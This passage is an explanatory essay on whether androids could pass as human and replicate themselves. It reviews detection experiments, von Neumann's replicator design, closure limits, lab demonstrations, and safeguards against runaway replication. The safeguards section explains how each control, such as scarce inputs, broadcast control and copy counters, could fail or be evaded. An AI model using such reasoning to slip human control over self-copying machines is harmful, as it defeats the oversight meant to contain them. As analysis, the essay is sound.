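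Robohub's *What's new in robotics this week?* (2015) describes a five-second test with another android, Actroid F. It sat beside a woman in the same outfit, and volunteers had to say which of the two was human. The researchers then seated two real people side by side, and about half of the volunteers could not say which was the robot. This second result shows that five seconds is too short for people to be sure that someone is human when they expect a robot. Robohub gives no score for the first part, which would have been a better measure of whether the android could pass.

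Corti and Gillespie cite a 2011 field study with a longer exposure, in which researchers left a geminoid, an android copy of a living person, sitting more or less passively in a public space. Most people reported afterwards that they had seen a robot, although nobody had asked them to look for one. The minority who reported nothing may have taken it for a person or may not have looked at it.

These androids are more than ten years old. Newer ones have better faces, but people should still notice their stiff expressions and slow reactions well within a minute of conversation.

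### Real bodies with artificial words and faces

Corti and Gillespie had a person speak a chatbot's replies to find out how a human body would affect people's responses to a machine. They coined the word "echoborg" for a person who speaks only the words that a computer program chooses. A researcher typed what each volunteer said into the chatbot and read its replies over a radio link to a young woman with a hidden earpiece, who repeated them aloud. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had used a similar method in the 1970s, supplying the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed that the words were not the children's own.

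The first of the three echoborg studies was a Turing test, so the judges knew that one of their two partners was a chatbot. Some judges read the replies on a screen, while those in the echoborg group heard two women speak them from about six feet away. The human voice and body raised the chatbot's rating for human-likeness from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but 18 of the 20 judges in the echoborg group still identified the human correctly, as did all 21 in the text group.

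In the second study, volunteers were much more likely to mistake a chatbot's words for a person's when a person spoke them. They had to decide whether their partner was using a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from the same chatbot, but 22 of the 28 volunteers who heard a woman speak them face to face thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read them on a screen.

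The third study comes closest to infiltration because the researchers didn't mention chatbots, and volunteers thought they were having a ten-minute chat with another participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies (67%) said they had been talking to a program or robot. Only 3 of the 20 who had met the woman (15%) said so. The chatbots were poor by today's standards, and replies took four to six seconds on average in the conversations that the researchers timed.

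Fifteen of the 20 volunteers suspected that the woman was acting or following a script, and some supposed that the study was about shy people or people with a disability. They looked for explanations that fitted a living woman because they could see one in front of them. Being in a laboratory may have made them more likely to suspect acting, so people at a party might have been less suspicious.

Experiments with silicone masks test the opposite substitution, an artificial face on a real body. The masks cover the whole head and neck, with close-fitting holes for the wearer's eyes, nostrils and mouth. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, seated a masked man on a bench at a British or Japanese university. They pointed him out to passers-by 5 or 20 metres away and asked them to rate his face for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. Of 160 people who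 saw a realistic mask, 2 mentioned it unprompted. The total rose to 5 when the researchers asked whether anything was unusual. All 5 had stood at the nearer distance.

*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people notice a realistic mask at close range. At the London Science Museum, 54 visitors acted as border officers and compared a masked traveller two metres away with his passport photograph. Asked whether there was any other reason to refuse him entry, 13% mentioned a mask. Of the rest, 11% ticked "disguise" on a list of possible problems, fewer than suspected him of lying about his trip. After reading that the traveller sometimes wore a mask, 90% of the visitors said he was wearing one. That figure probably overstates how well they could detect the mask, because some may have taken the hint, and the researchers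 never asked the same question about a bare face.

In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) showed participants photographs of a mask and a real face and asked which was which. Participants were wrong 33% of the time when they had half a second to look, and 20% of the time when they could look for as long as they liked.

Compared with the curtain test, the mask results suggest that silicone skin was not the main reason people detected Ishiguro's android. Most people spotted the motionless android in two seconds. Hardly anyone reported that a living man was wearing a silicone mask, though they had time to study his face and answer questions about it. The experiments measured detection differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The man had real eyes, and he breathed, blinked and shifted his weight. The mask did mute his smiles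 and frowns, and Sanders and colleagues expected it to interfere with sounds such as "b" and "p", but nobody in the courtyard had to talk to him.

In both sets of experiments, the deception worked because people saw a real human body. Only one part was artificial, and people explained it away. An android would have to imitate all at once the hundreds of ordinary details that a real body supplies. Better chatbots do not remove this problem, because the body, not the words, is now the weakest part of the imitation. Today, a person hired to repeat a program's words from an earpiece would be more convincing in a room than an android.

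### IRON and the opposite mistake

People can also take a machine for a person in disguise. XPENG's IRON robot crossed a stage in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025 with a slow, feminine walk. newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) reports murmurs in the audience that it was "just a woman in a suit". Playtech's *Chinezii au un robot umanoid care se mișcă atât de natural* (2026) attributes the doubts to its posture, gait and hip movements.

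The company's founder, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's insides the next morning, but doubts remained. An hour before another event that evening, the company decided to give a live demonstration. Staff switched IRON on and cut open the covering of one leg in front of the audience, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The robot then walked off. Some people were still not convinced, and Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* records a theory that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

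The episode is evidence that a machine can pass as human, but only in a narrow sense. Viewers thought IRON was a woman in a robot costume, which would hide the face, eyes and skin that usually give an android away. IRON passed on its shape and walk alone, over a short distance on a flat stage or in a video. A similar robot in a motorcycle helmet, jacket and gloves might well cross a car park without attracting attention.

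It also helped that people knew robots walked badly, so a good walk looked like evidence of a person. Each robot that walks well weakens that assumption, and the same performance might convince fewer people now.

Suspicion makes androids easier to catch, but it also leads people to mistake real humans for fakes, as the Actroid test showed. When Sanders and colleagues told passers-by that the man on the bench might be wearing a mask, 42.5% of those who had seen a realistic mask said that he was. So did 8.6% of those who had seen a bare face. If androids were rare, a similar error rate would mean that nearly everyone accused was human. Suppose that people were equally good at spotting androids, and that one person in 10,000 was an android. In a city of a million, they would correctly accuse about 43 of the 100 androids and wrongly accuse about 86,000 humans.

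### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but that this warmth turns abruptly to unease when a robot is almost human and returns only when the robot can't be told from a person. Mori also thought that movement would make the reaction stronger. If Mori is right, an android that nearly passes as human would make people more uneasy than one that is plainly a machine, and perhaps lead them to look more closely.

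There is some evidence that very humanlike machines unsettle people. Volunteers in the Actroid F study reported anxiety and even fear. Corti and Gillespie cite a 2014 study in which people found very humanlike androids more threatening than less humanlike robots. They also cite a brain-imaging study that traced part of the unease to a mismatch between human looks and mechanical motion.

Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, found no such drop in liking. They seated 32 students one metre from Ishiguro, from his android copy, and from the same android wearing a visor with lights. Each asked the student a simple question. The students rated Ishiguro as clearly more humanlike than the androids, but liked the androids about as much. Giving the android more movement did not change how much they liked it.

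A group of 32 is small, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The questionnaires also called the android a robot, so the students may have judged it by the standard of other robots. Bartneck and colleagues raise a similar possibility. There is also some doubt about what Mori meant to measure. Translators have usually rendered his term *shinwa-kan* as "familiarity", while Bartneck and colleagues argue for "likeability". The valley is probably best treated as an effect that occurs with some robots in some situations, rather than a law that applies to every android.

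Behaviour may matter as much as looks. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues had 50 people talk and make decisions with Pepper, a commercial robot that nobody would mistake for a human. Pepper sometimes gave good advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.

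The mistakes reduced participants' trust in both versions of the robot. When the expressive version made them, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with affection, also rose. The more oxytocin a participant had during those mistakes, the less they trusted the robot and the less often they took its advice. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the hormone reflected suspicion. Pepper looks far too mechanical to test Mori's curve, but an android needs lively expressions to seem human, and the finding suggests that those expressions may make people more suspicious of it when it makes a social mistake.

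People can feel uneasy, though, without realizing that they are dealing with a machine. The woman in the third echoborg study had a real face, yet volunteers rated their comfort with her at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for text on a screen. Most of them still took her for a person. Sanders and colleagues had expected that a vague sense of eeriness might lead nearly everyone to guess "mask" when given the choice, but fewer than half did. An infiltrator that made people uncomfortable would have few friends, but it could go a long time before anyone suspected a machine.

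### Whether people know what marks a human

Judges in the text experiments took typing mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person. A machine can fake all of these, so people may not know what to look for.

Epstein, Bordyug and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the search for the perfect blade runner*, tried to measure how well people know the differences between humans and machines. Their online test had 66 multiple-choice questions covering eight areas of difference, including emotions, relationships, reasoning, culture and anatomy. It was taken by 42,063 people from 88 countries, and many did surprisingly badly, even on simple questions about relationships or the human body. They did best on questions about human thinking and worst on those about the subtleties of human communication.

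The test by Epstein and colleagues does not quite support their inference that most people will have great difficulty telling advanced machines from humans, because no participant had to pick out a machine. The participants were also volunteers who had found the test online, just over half of them from the United States and Canada, so they may not represent people in general. More importantly, Epstein and colleagues suggest that people know more than they can put into words. Someone who cannot list the signs of a living face may still see at once that a face is wrong, much as most people can hear a foreign accent without being able to describe it. For example, the volunteers in Ishiguro's curtain test could spot a motionless android without a theory of human nature.

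Part of the 2022 argument is also out of date, because language models have since passed Turing's typed test and conversation has become one of the least reliable ways to identify a machine. Epstein and colleagues had written that computers had not yet mastered human language and that no machine had passed even the typed test. Their advice to watch for generic human behaviour holds up better. A convincing person needs a particular history, tastes and mannerisms that fit together, and GPT-4.5 did far better once it had a character to play.

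They also point out that an android would be easier to catch with physical tests, such as taking an x-ray or checking whether it bleeds. A builder could add fake blood, but a metal skeleton and a battery would be much harder to hide from an x-ray. These tests require no skill in reading people, but people rarely have reason to use them in ordinary social life.

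## What a machine needs in order to copy itself

For this scenario to happen, an android that could pass as human would also have to copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the main idea of how a machine could do that by 1948, before the first industrial robot was built.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann described a machine that could build others as complicated as itself. Living things already reproduce this way, and over long periods of evolution some become more complicated. He wanted to explain how this was possible, because a machine must hold a full description of whatever it builds and also have the means to carry the description out, which seems to make the builder more complicated than its product. A line of machines building machines would then get simpler with every generation. Von Neumann concluded that this decline occurs only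 below some minimum level of complexity.

### Von Neumann's design

The design has three working parts and a set of instructions:

- The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine, collects the parts and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, takes a description and duplicates it without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.
- The description is a physical object that works like a punched tape.

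Call the three working parts together D, and write d(D) for the description of D. The machine then copies itself in four steps:

1. D starts with d(D) inside it.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows d(D) and builds a second D. The new machine has no description yet.
3. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates d(D).
4. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

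The new machine now has everything that the first one had, so it can begin again at step 1. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, puts the logic in a few lines, where X is any machine:

(A, d(X)) → X

(B, d(X)) → d(X)

(D, d(X)) → (X, d(X))

Since X can be any machine, it can be D itself, and the last line becomes (D, d(D)) → (D, d(D)).

The constructor could not do this alone. Given its own description, it would build a second constructor, but the second would have no description to work from and could not build a third. The copier alone only duplicates the tape it is given.

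Von Neumann's design also avoids an infinite regress. If the description had to cover everything in the offspring, it would have to cover the offspring's copy of the description, which would contain a further description, and so on for ever. The machine instead uses the same description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore has to cover D but not itself.

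Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that a quine, a computer program that prints its own text, has the same structure. An English version would be:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this line writes out the same line. Its words appear once as an instruction and once as text to copy, and no third version is needed.

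Cells work in much the same way. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) matches the constructor to the ribosomes that build proteins, the copier to the enzyme RNA polymerase, and the description to the genetic code. Von Neumann had separated the two uses of the description several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Bacteria are good evidence that a physical system can copy itself this way, though they build themselves from molecules rather than motors and steel.

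A replicator of this kind can also make other things. If the description covers both D and another machine F, D will build a copy of itself and an F. The logic allows F to be an android. A change to F's part of the description would pass to later generations without harming replication, so a replicator could give each batch of androids new faces.

A system that can run any computation, however, cannot necessarily copy itself. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. It can run any computation, but no active pattern in it can multiply without limit. The theorem sets no limit on robots, because our own world plainly does allow replication.

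### Where the parts come from

Von Neumann's machine sits in a reservoir full of floating, ready-made parts of about a dozen kinds. He did not explain who makes the parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, adds that the design leaves out fuel and energy and has no means of repairing damage.

Von Neumann never designed a physical self-replicating machine in detail, and Freitas and Merkle describe his account of one as very informal. His most developed version was a pattern on a grid of cells, which he left unfinished when he died in 1957. One machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

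How impressive a replicator is depends heavily on the parts it starts with. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA study from 1980, describes a hypothetical row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then does the same for the next. Each robot has in a sense made another, but nearly all the work went into building the robots before the first fuse arrived. At the other extreme, the study describes a machine that could copy itself from a cloud of loose atoms.

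People fall between the two. By the study's estimate, specifying a 100-kilogram body of randomly arranged atoms would take about 10²⁸ bits of information, whereas human chromosomes hold only about 10¹⁰. The rest comes from a rich and orderly environment that supplies food, air and much else.

### Three kinds of closure

The NASA team wanted a factory that could use lunar soil as its raw material. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, put up solar panels, mine the ground, refine the soil, make parts and assemble them. After a year of setting up, it would produce its own weight in machinery every year. The design was rough, so the team's estimate of the power needed ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

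To judge whether such a factory could really copy itself, the team asked whether it had closure, which comes in three kinds:

- Matter closure: the system can process materials in every way that its own construction requires.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to power that construction.
- Information closure: it can direct and control every step.

A system can have one kind of closure without the others. A lunar factory that made all its own parts while engineers on Earth steered its robots would have matter closure but not information closure. A system with full closure still needs energy and raw materials from outside, such as sunlight and ore, but it can collect them without help.

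The study also split closure into three practical tests. Qualitative closure means that the system can make every kind of part, quantitative closure means that it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means that it can make them fast enough. A workshop trying to copy a robot with 76 motors, one for each degree of freedom in XPENG's IRON, has qualitative closure for motors if it can wind one. It fails the quantitative test if it has copper for only 50. It fails the throughput test if each motor takes a day and the workshop's own machines wear out after two months, before the 76th motor is finished.

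Filling one gap often opens others. A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a bearing grinder, and the grinder may contain a part that the factory cannot make. Whether this process ever stops depends on how many new kinds of part each existing kind calls for, on average. If the design starts with 1,000 kinds and each calls for r new ones, the total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

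as long as r is less than 1. With r at 0.5 the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds of part, and with r at 0.9 it ends up with 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. Nobody has measured r for a real factory, and the study admits that the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to reach. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. A simple design using 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms of soil for full closure, while a design using the 84 elements used in American industry needed nearly 3,000. Both could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. A modern android would probably be closer to the second design, since its magnets, batteries, sensors and chips use many scarce elements.

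### Vitamin parts

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving up on full closure and supplying the hardest parts ready-made, as "vitamin parts". The name fits because people can build nearly all of their bodies from food but have to eat vitamin C, which they cannot make.

Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a system could supply 90 to 96% of its own materials, leaving 4 to 10% as vitamin parts. People who discuss self-replication often borrow these paper estimates, but Freitas and Merkle note that they come from particular manufacturing projects that did not involve replication, such as a plant for making solar cells on the Moon. A plant that makes 96% of a solar cell might make a far smaller share of itself.

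A percentage by weight can also mislead because the missing parts are often light but indispensable. Microchips are the standard example. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tonnes may outweigh the few ounces of chips inside it by about 35,000 to 1. At that ratio, a robot with 100 grams of chips would need a 3.5-tonne chip-making machine. A whole plant would weigh even more, since it needs many different machines as well as purified silicon and very clean air, so a human-sized robot could not carry the equipment to make its own chips.

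Freitas and Merkle argue that the problem would largely disappear at a much smaller scale. A proposed molecular arm of about 4 million atoms would have only around 50 parts, so it would weigh about 50 times as much as its average part. It could in theory place its own weight in atoms in four seconds. But the arm is only a design, and its speed is an assumption.

Another option is to use cruder electronics. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed building lunar machines from about ten basic materials, with vacuum tubes in place of microchips. Tubes can be made from metal and glass, and are much easier to make than microchips. They would be impractical in an android, however, because a tube computer that could run speech and facial movement would be many times the size of a building. Even in Ellery's plan, Earth might at first have to supply the circuits,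 motors and sensors, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*.

### What whole economies prove

One strong argument for the possibility of full closure is that the factories of an industrial economy, taken together, made all their own machines, since the machines could not have come from anywhere else. Freitas and Merkle quote this argument about the United States, but the whole world is a safer example today, because no country makes everything its factories use.

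The NASA study makes a related argument. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite number of machines, performing a finite number of operations, can make them. This is correct, but the number of machines and operations could still be enormous.

Single companies have come close to closure for simpler products. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, covered 1,100 acres and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. The ore, coal and rubber came from Ford's own mines and plantations. Freitas and Merkle credit it with almost complete closure for cars. But copying River Rouge itself would have been much harder, because the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and railway.

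One objection is that an economy contains people, who run the machines and have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that people who did not age could keep an economy going without having children, and that a system which builds all of its own structure is self-replicating whoever controls it. The second reply works by definition and is enough to show that matter and energy closure are possible. It does little to support the infiltration scenario, because people running the replicator would know about it.

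For information closure, Freitas and Merkle point instead to computer viruses, which copy themselves with nobody in control. But a virus only has to direct the copying of a file, which computers already do perfectly. Directing a foundry is much harder, because moulds crack and tools wear down. Better AI could overcome much of that difficulty, but it would still need a physical foundry.

The industrial economy shows that closure is possible at that scale, with people as part of the system. It doesn't settle whether a system the size of a city block could achieve closure, and it gives no reason to expect this of a machine the size of a person.

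### How outside parts limit growth

With full closure, growth could be very fast. In the NASA study's basic case, each 100-tonne factory builds one copy per working year after the first, so the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

or 512 after ten. If all the factories work together on each new one, and every new one joins in as soon as it is ready, the population grows about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling. There would then be 12,367 factories after ten working years, with an output of over 1.2 million tonnes a year. The team allowed two calendar years for each working year, so this would take twenty years in all. Crowding could slow growth well before that, because a factory surrounded by others has nowhere to build.

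Vitamin parts change the calculation. Suppose that a robot weighs 62 kilograms, as IRON does, and that a population of such robots and their tools has 95% closure. This is a generous assumption taken from the space estimates, and no humanoid robot has come anywhere near it. Each copy then needs

62 kg × 0.05 = 3.1 kg

of outside parts. That sounds like very little, and for the first few copies it is. But if every robot makes one copy a year, the parts needed also double every year. In the twentieth year the robots would need about 1,625 tonnes of them.

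Now suppose that the outside supply is fixed at 310 kilograms a year, enough for 100 copies. The number of new robots in a year is whichever is smaller, the number of existing robots or 100:

| Year | Robots with unlimited outside parts | Robots with 310 kg of outside parts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 428 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,428 |

For seven years the two populations are identical. After that, the first keeps doubling while the second grows linearly, by 100 a year. Anyone who watched only the early years could easily mistake the second for the first.

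With a fixed yearly supply of outside parts, raising closure speeds up growth but leaves it linear. At 99% closure, each copy would need 0.62 kilograms of outside parts, and the same supply would allow 500 copies a year. Exponential growth can continue only if closure is complete or the supply grows as fast as the robot population. If the robots have a single stockpile instead of a yearly delivery, they stop copying themselves when it runs out.

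In practice, the scarcest part sets the limit. A population with tonnes of spare motors and no processors can't make a single working copy.

### Safeguards

If a replicator needs matter, energy and information closure, people can stop it by withholding any one of them. The Foresight guidelines deliberately use this. A replicator that depends on an artificial ingredient or fuel lacks matter or energy closure. One under broadcast control lacks information closure, because the designer leaves the full description out of the machine. In von Neumann's terms, the parent has no description to pass to its offspring, so copying stops when the transmitter is turned off.

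Other parts of the guidelines cover replicators that do carry their own description. Freitas and Merkle list encryption that turns the whole blueprint into nonsense after a single copying error, so that a faulty copy fails instead of evolving. The guidelines also include audit trails of each replication, and control signals that run through the whole device so that no piece can work alone. They would limit access to the manufacturing technology to people who accept the rules, while leaving most finished products freely available, and they suggest cheaper insurance for developers who comply.

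The guidelines were voluntary. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, was the first to support them and wanted funding agencies to require them. Freeman Dyson, who had warned in 1972 of ecological disaster, thought they might be "a bit too cautious" but said that people could relax them later. The guidelines were meant for microscopic machines, though nearly all of the measures would also suit a robot.

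Ellery and others have since worked out versions for large machines on the Moon. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so a lunar replicator that needs salt for its chemistry would have to import it from Earth. *Life without organic molecules* treats this dependence as a safeguard, since cutting off the supply would stop the copying. *To evolve or not to evolve* adds other safeguards, such as withholding tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, fixing the machine's neural network so that it cannot learn, and limiting its computing power.

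In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) considers a limit modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. A simple version would be a counter that drops by one in both parent and offspring each time a machine copies itself, and blocks further copies at zero. A machine that started with a count of ten could then give rise to a population of at most 1,024 machines, including itself.

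Each of these measures has a weakness that matters for a replicator on Earth:

- An outside part is a good safeguard only if it is hard to get. Salt would control a replicator on the Moon, but on Earth it is in every supermarket. Standard motors, batteries and processors are also on open sale, and a replicator that could pass as human, or simply order online, could buy them.
- A clever enough replicator might redesign itself to do without the missing part. The guidelines' authors were thinking mainly of machines that follow a fixed program.
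- Broadcast control fails if the replicator can store its instructions or if someone else takes over the transmitter. Storage is no longer an obstacle. The NASA team put the program for its entire lunar factory at no more than 10¹² bits, which was about the limit of computer memory in 1980. That is 125 gigabytes, and an ordinary phone can hold it.
- A copy counter fails if even one machine loses it. That machine's descendants keep multiplying after all the others have stopped, and soon make up almost the whole population.

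All of these safeguards also depend on the builder choosing to include them, and someone deliberately making infiltrators would leave them out. The need for advanced chips, which nobody designed as a safeguard, is probably more reliable. A hostile builder needs these chips as much as an honest one does, and only a few very large and expensive plants can make them. That protection would weaken if much smaller plants could produce good chips, or if the replicator's owner gained control of a large plant.

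## Machines that have made copies, in laboratories and factories

Machines have made working copies of themselves since the 1950s, but no machine has made all of its own parts. The demonstrations differ in what parts the builders supplied, how much a human did, how many generations followed and how complex the copied machine was. A parent machine has less to do when the supplied parts are more complete, as with the NASA study's robots, which each lacked only a fuse.

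### Blocks, tracks and cubes

The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the future physicist, built replicators without motors. In *A Self-Reproducing Analogue* (1957), they described blocks of two shapes, A and B, lying in a tray. When someone shook the tray from side to side, loose blocks bumped into each other without joining. But if the Penroses first hooked an A and a B together, the pair tilted its neighbours so that they hooked in the same way. AB pairs produced more AB pairs, and BA pairs more BA pairs, until the loose blocks ran out.

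Each pair passes on one bit of information, the choice between AB and BA, and the person shaking the tray supplies all the energy. This is real replication, because the seed determines what its neighbours become, but it shows that a machine can replicate without being able to do much else.

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built robots that could drive around, pick up parts and fit them together. In 2003 the group demonstrated a small robot, made largely of Lego, that assembled a copy of itself from a few large prefabricated sections without anyone steering it. A robot from 2007 joined seven sections and had no memory, so it couldn't store what von Neumann called a description of itself. People had instead built much of that description into the layout of its workspace, which guided the robot from one part to the next. The group also worked towards simpler starting parts,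 which is harder because the robot has to do more of the work.

*Self-reproducing Machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot made of identical cubes about ten centimetres across. Each cube had a motor that swivelled one half, magnets to grip its neighbours, and a computer with the full copying program. A tower of four cubes bent over, set a cube on the table, then fetched more cubes from two feeding points and stacked them on top. As the new tower grew, it bent to help with its own assembly. The process took about two and a half minutes with nobody at the controls, though a person kept refilling the feeding points and the cubes drew their power through the table. The new tower could in principle have repeated the process, but it could only stack cubes.

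The cubes had to be in known places, a requirement that Griffith, Goldwater and Jacobson (2005) removed in *Self-Replication from Random Parts*. Their parts were electronic tiles of two kinds that drifted on a cushion of air. A short string of tiles served as a template. Loose tiles bumped into it at random, the right kind latched on at each position, and the finished row separated as a new string, similar to the way DNA copies itself. A string can also carry more information than a pair of Penrose blocks, since five tiles of two kinds can form 2⁵, or 32, patterns. But the strings only copied themselves, and each tile needed its own electronics to take part.

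### A printer and clusters of frog cells

By contrast, RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in the mid-2000s, makes parts but can't assemble them. The first version printed about half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. The rest, including the motors, electronics and metal rods, had to be supplied, and a person put everything together.

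The first RepRap built with parts printed by another RepRap was working in 2008, and hobbyists went on to build thousands of these printers and their descendants. RepRap has had more generations than any other machine in this section. But each new printer needed a person who wanted it enough to spend days building it. Bowyer compared this dependence on people to a flower's dependence on bees. Saying that a RepRap prints half its parts also overstates how much of itself it makes, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor.

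Xenobots hold the record for successive generations without human assembly. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) described them in *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms*. A xenobot is a cluster of frog embryo cells with tiny beating hairs that let it swim. The researchers put about a dozen in a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. Piles that were large enough stuck together, grew hairs of their own and were swimming within about five days.

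Round xenobots produced at most two further generations before the piles of cells became too small to develop. The researchers then used a computer to search through simulated shapes and found a C shape that gathered cells better. Xenobots with this shape produced up to four generations, but their offspring were round and so did not inherit the improvement. People also had to supply fresh cells for each generation.

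Xenobots are living tissue rather than manufactured machines, and they do not bring self-replicating machines that pass as humans much closer. Like the cubes, they make copies from parts that are already complex. A frog cell already contains its own power supply, machinery and instructions, so the parent only has to push enough cells together.

### Robots that grow

Hod Lipson worked on the cubes at Cornell University and later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory produced the two most recent demonstrations. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) studies growth rather than copying. It defines a robot's growth as metabolism if the robot takes in only energy and parts of the kinds it already has, and if no outside machinery helps it except robots made of the same parts.

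Their part is the Truss Link, a battery-powered bar that weighs 280 grams and stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres. The magnets at its ends turn freely, so it can join other bars at almost any angle. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Six bars on a sloping carpet became a more capable robot in stages:

1. Three bars joined to make a triangle, and the other three made a three-pointed star.
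2. The triangle absorbed the star, which gave a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a small ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges.
4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster on a ten-degree slope.

A person at a keyboard controlled the bars throughout, partly by starting pre-programmed movements. The researchers adjusted the obstacle and flattened the carpet over 37 attempts at the folding step, while the operator learned the controls. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

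To find out how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues gave simulated bars random commands in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that it would have formed eventually, and that the bars could therefore grow even if they acted at random. That may be true, but a trained operator's success is weak evidence for it. When something happens in none of n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate (with 95% confidence) at

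3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%

At that rate, one tetrahedron would form in about 670 runs, or about 220 hours of random movement, and the true rate could be far lower.

One experiment came close to replication. A seven-bar robot stood over a slot in a raised platform, reached through it, and lifted the point where a triangle and a star were joined. It held that point up while the star's loose bars shuffled into place, forming a tetrahedron that dropped free and crawled away about ten minutes after the start. The researchers tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one worked three times in ten. The new robot was not a copy, because it had six bars and its helper had seven. It would have become one by picking up a seventh bar as a walking stick, as another tetrahedron had done in the earlier experiment. The group had therefore shown every step of making a copy, though not in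 a single run.

The robots could also repair themselves to some extent, an ability that von Neumann's design lacked. One dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with another it found nearby. But the robots make none of their own components. Each bar contains over $200 of bought components, so a seven-bar robot costs more than $1,400 in materials.

### Robotic budding

In October 2026, the same laboratory reported a complete copy in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The robots are built from modules, each with two triangular halves, two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and five magnets at each end. A module lies flat until its joints fold it up. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal, which has two rear flippers. Each kind of robot produced one copy.

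The seal's process began with a complete parent and five flat modules scattered around it. An operator watched the parent and steered it with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right. When the parent got close enough to a module, the magnets snapped together. Their pull varies with the inverse fourth power of distance, so halving the gap makes it sixteen times as strong. This meant the operator didn't have to line the parts up perfectly. Once all five modules were attached, they folded into a second seal while still joined to the first. The operator then started a programmed sequence in which the two bodies moved against each other until the magnets between them separated. The new seal then turned several times on command, which showed that it could move independently.

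Zhang and colleagues define a successful copy partly by its connections. Parent and offspring must have the same number of modules, joined in the same pattern. They point out that this is not enough, because a flat seal and a folded one have the same connections. They also calculate an index, σ, for where the modules ended up. If each robot has n modules,

σ = (original modules in the parent + collected modules in the offspring) ÷ 2n

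For the seal, σ is (5 + 5) ÷ 10 = 1, which is why the researchers call the process budding. If parent and offspring had exchanged one module, σ would have been (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8. An even mixture of old and new modules in both robots, as in some forms of cell division, would give about 0.5. The index does not measure how much of the assembly the parent did, so it would also be 1 if a person had put the second seal together by hand.

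Each demonstration was a single success, and no failure rate was published. Nobody tested whether either copy could make another, although both had the necessary hardware. A second generation would be less informative here than for a machine that makes its own parts, where faults can build up over generations because, for example, a worn lathe cuts worse parts. A seal with a worn joint still builds its copy from five new modules supplied by the laboratory.

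The cubes of 2005 copied themselves without an operator but needed parts in fixed places, while the new robots, the seal and the trilobite, can use scattered parts but need a person to find them. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control. This is probably the easiest problem to solve, because the operator only chooses among three movements and decides when to separate the robots. The project doesn't attempt the much larger problem of making the motors, batteries, magnets and microchips in each module.

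### A robot every ten minutes

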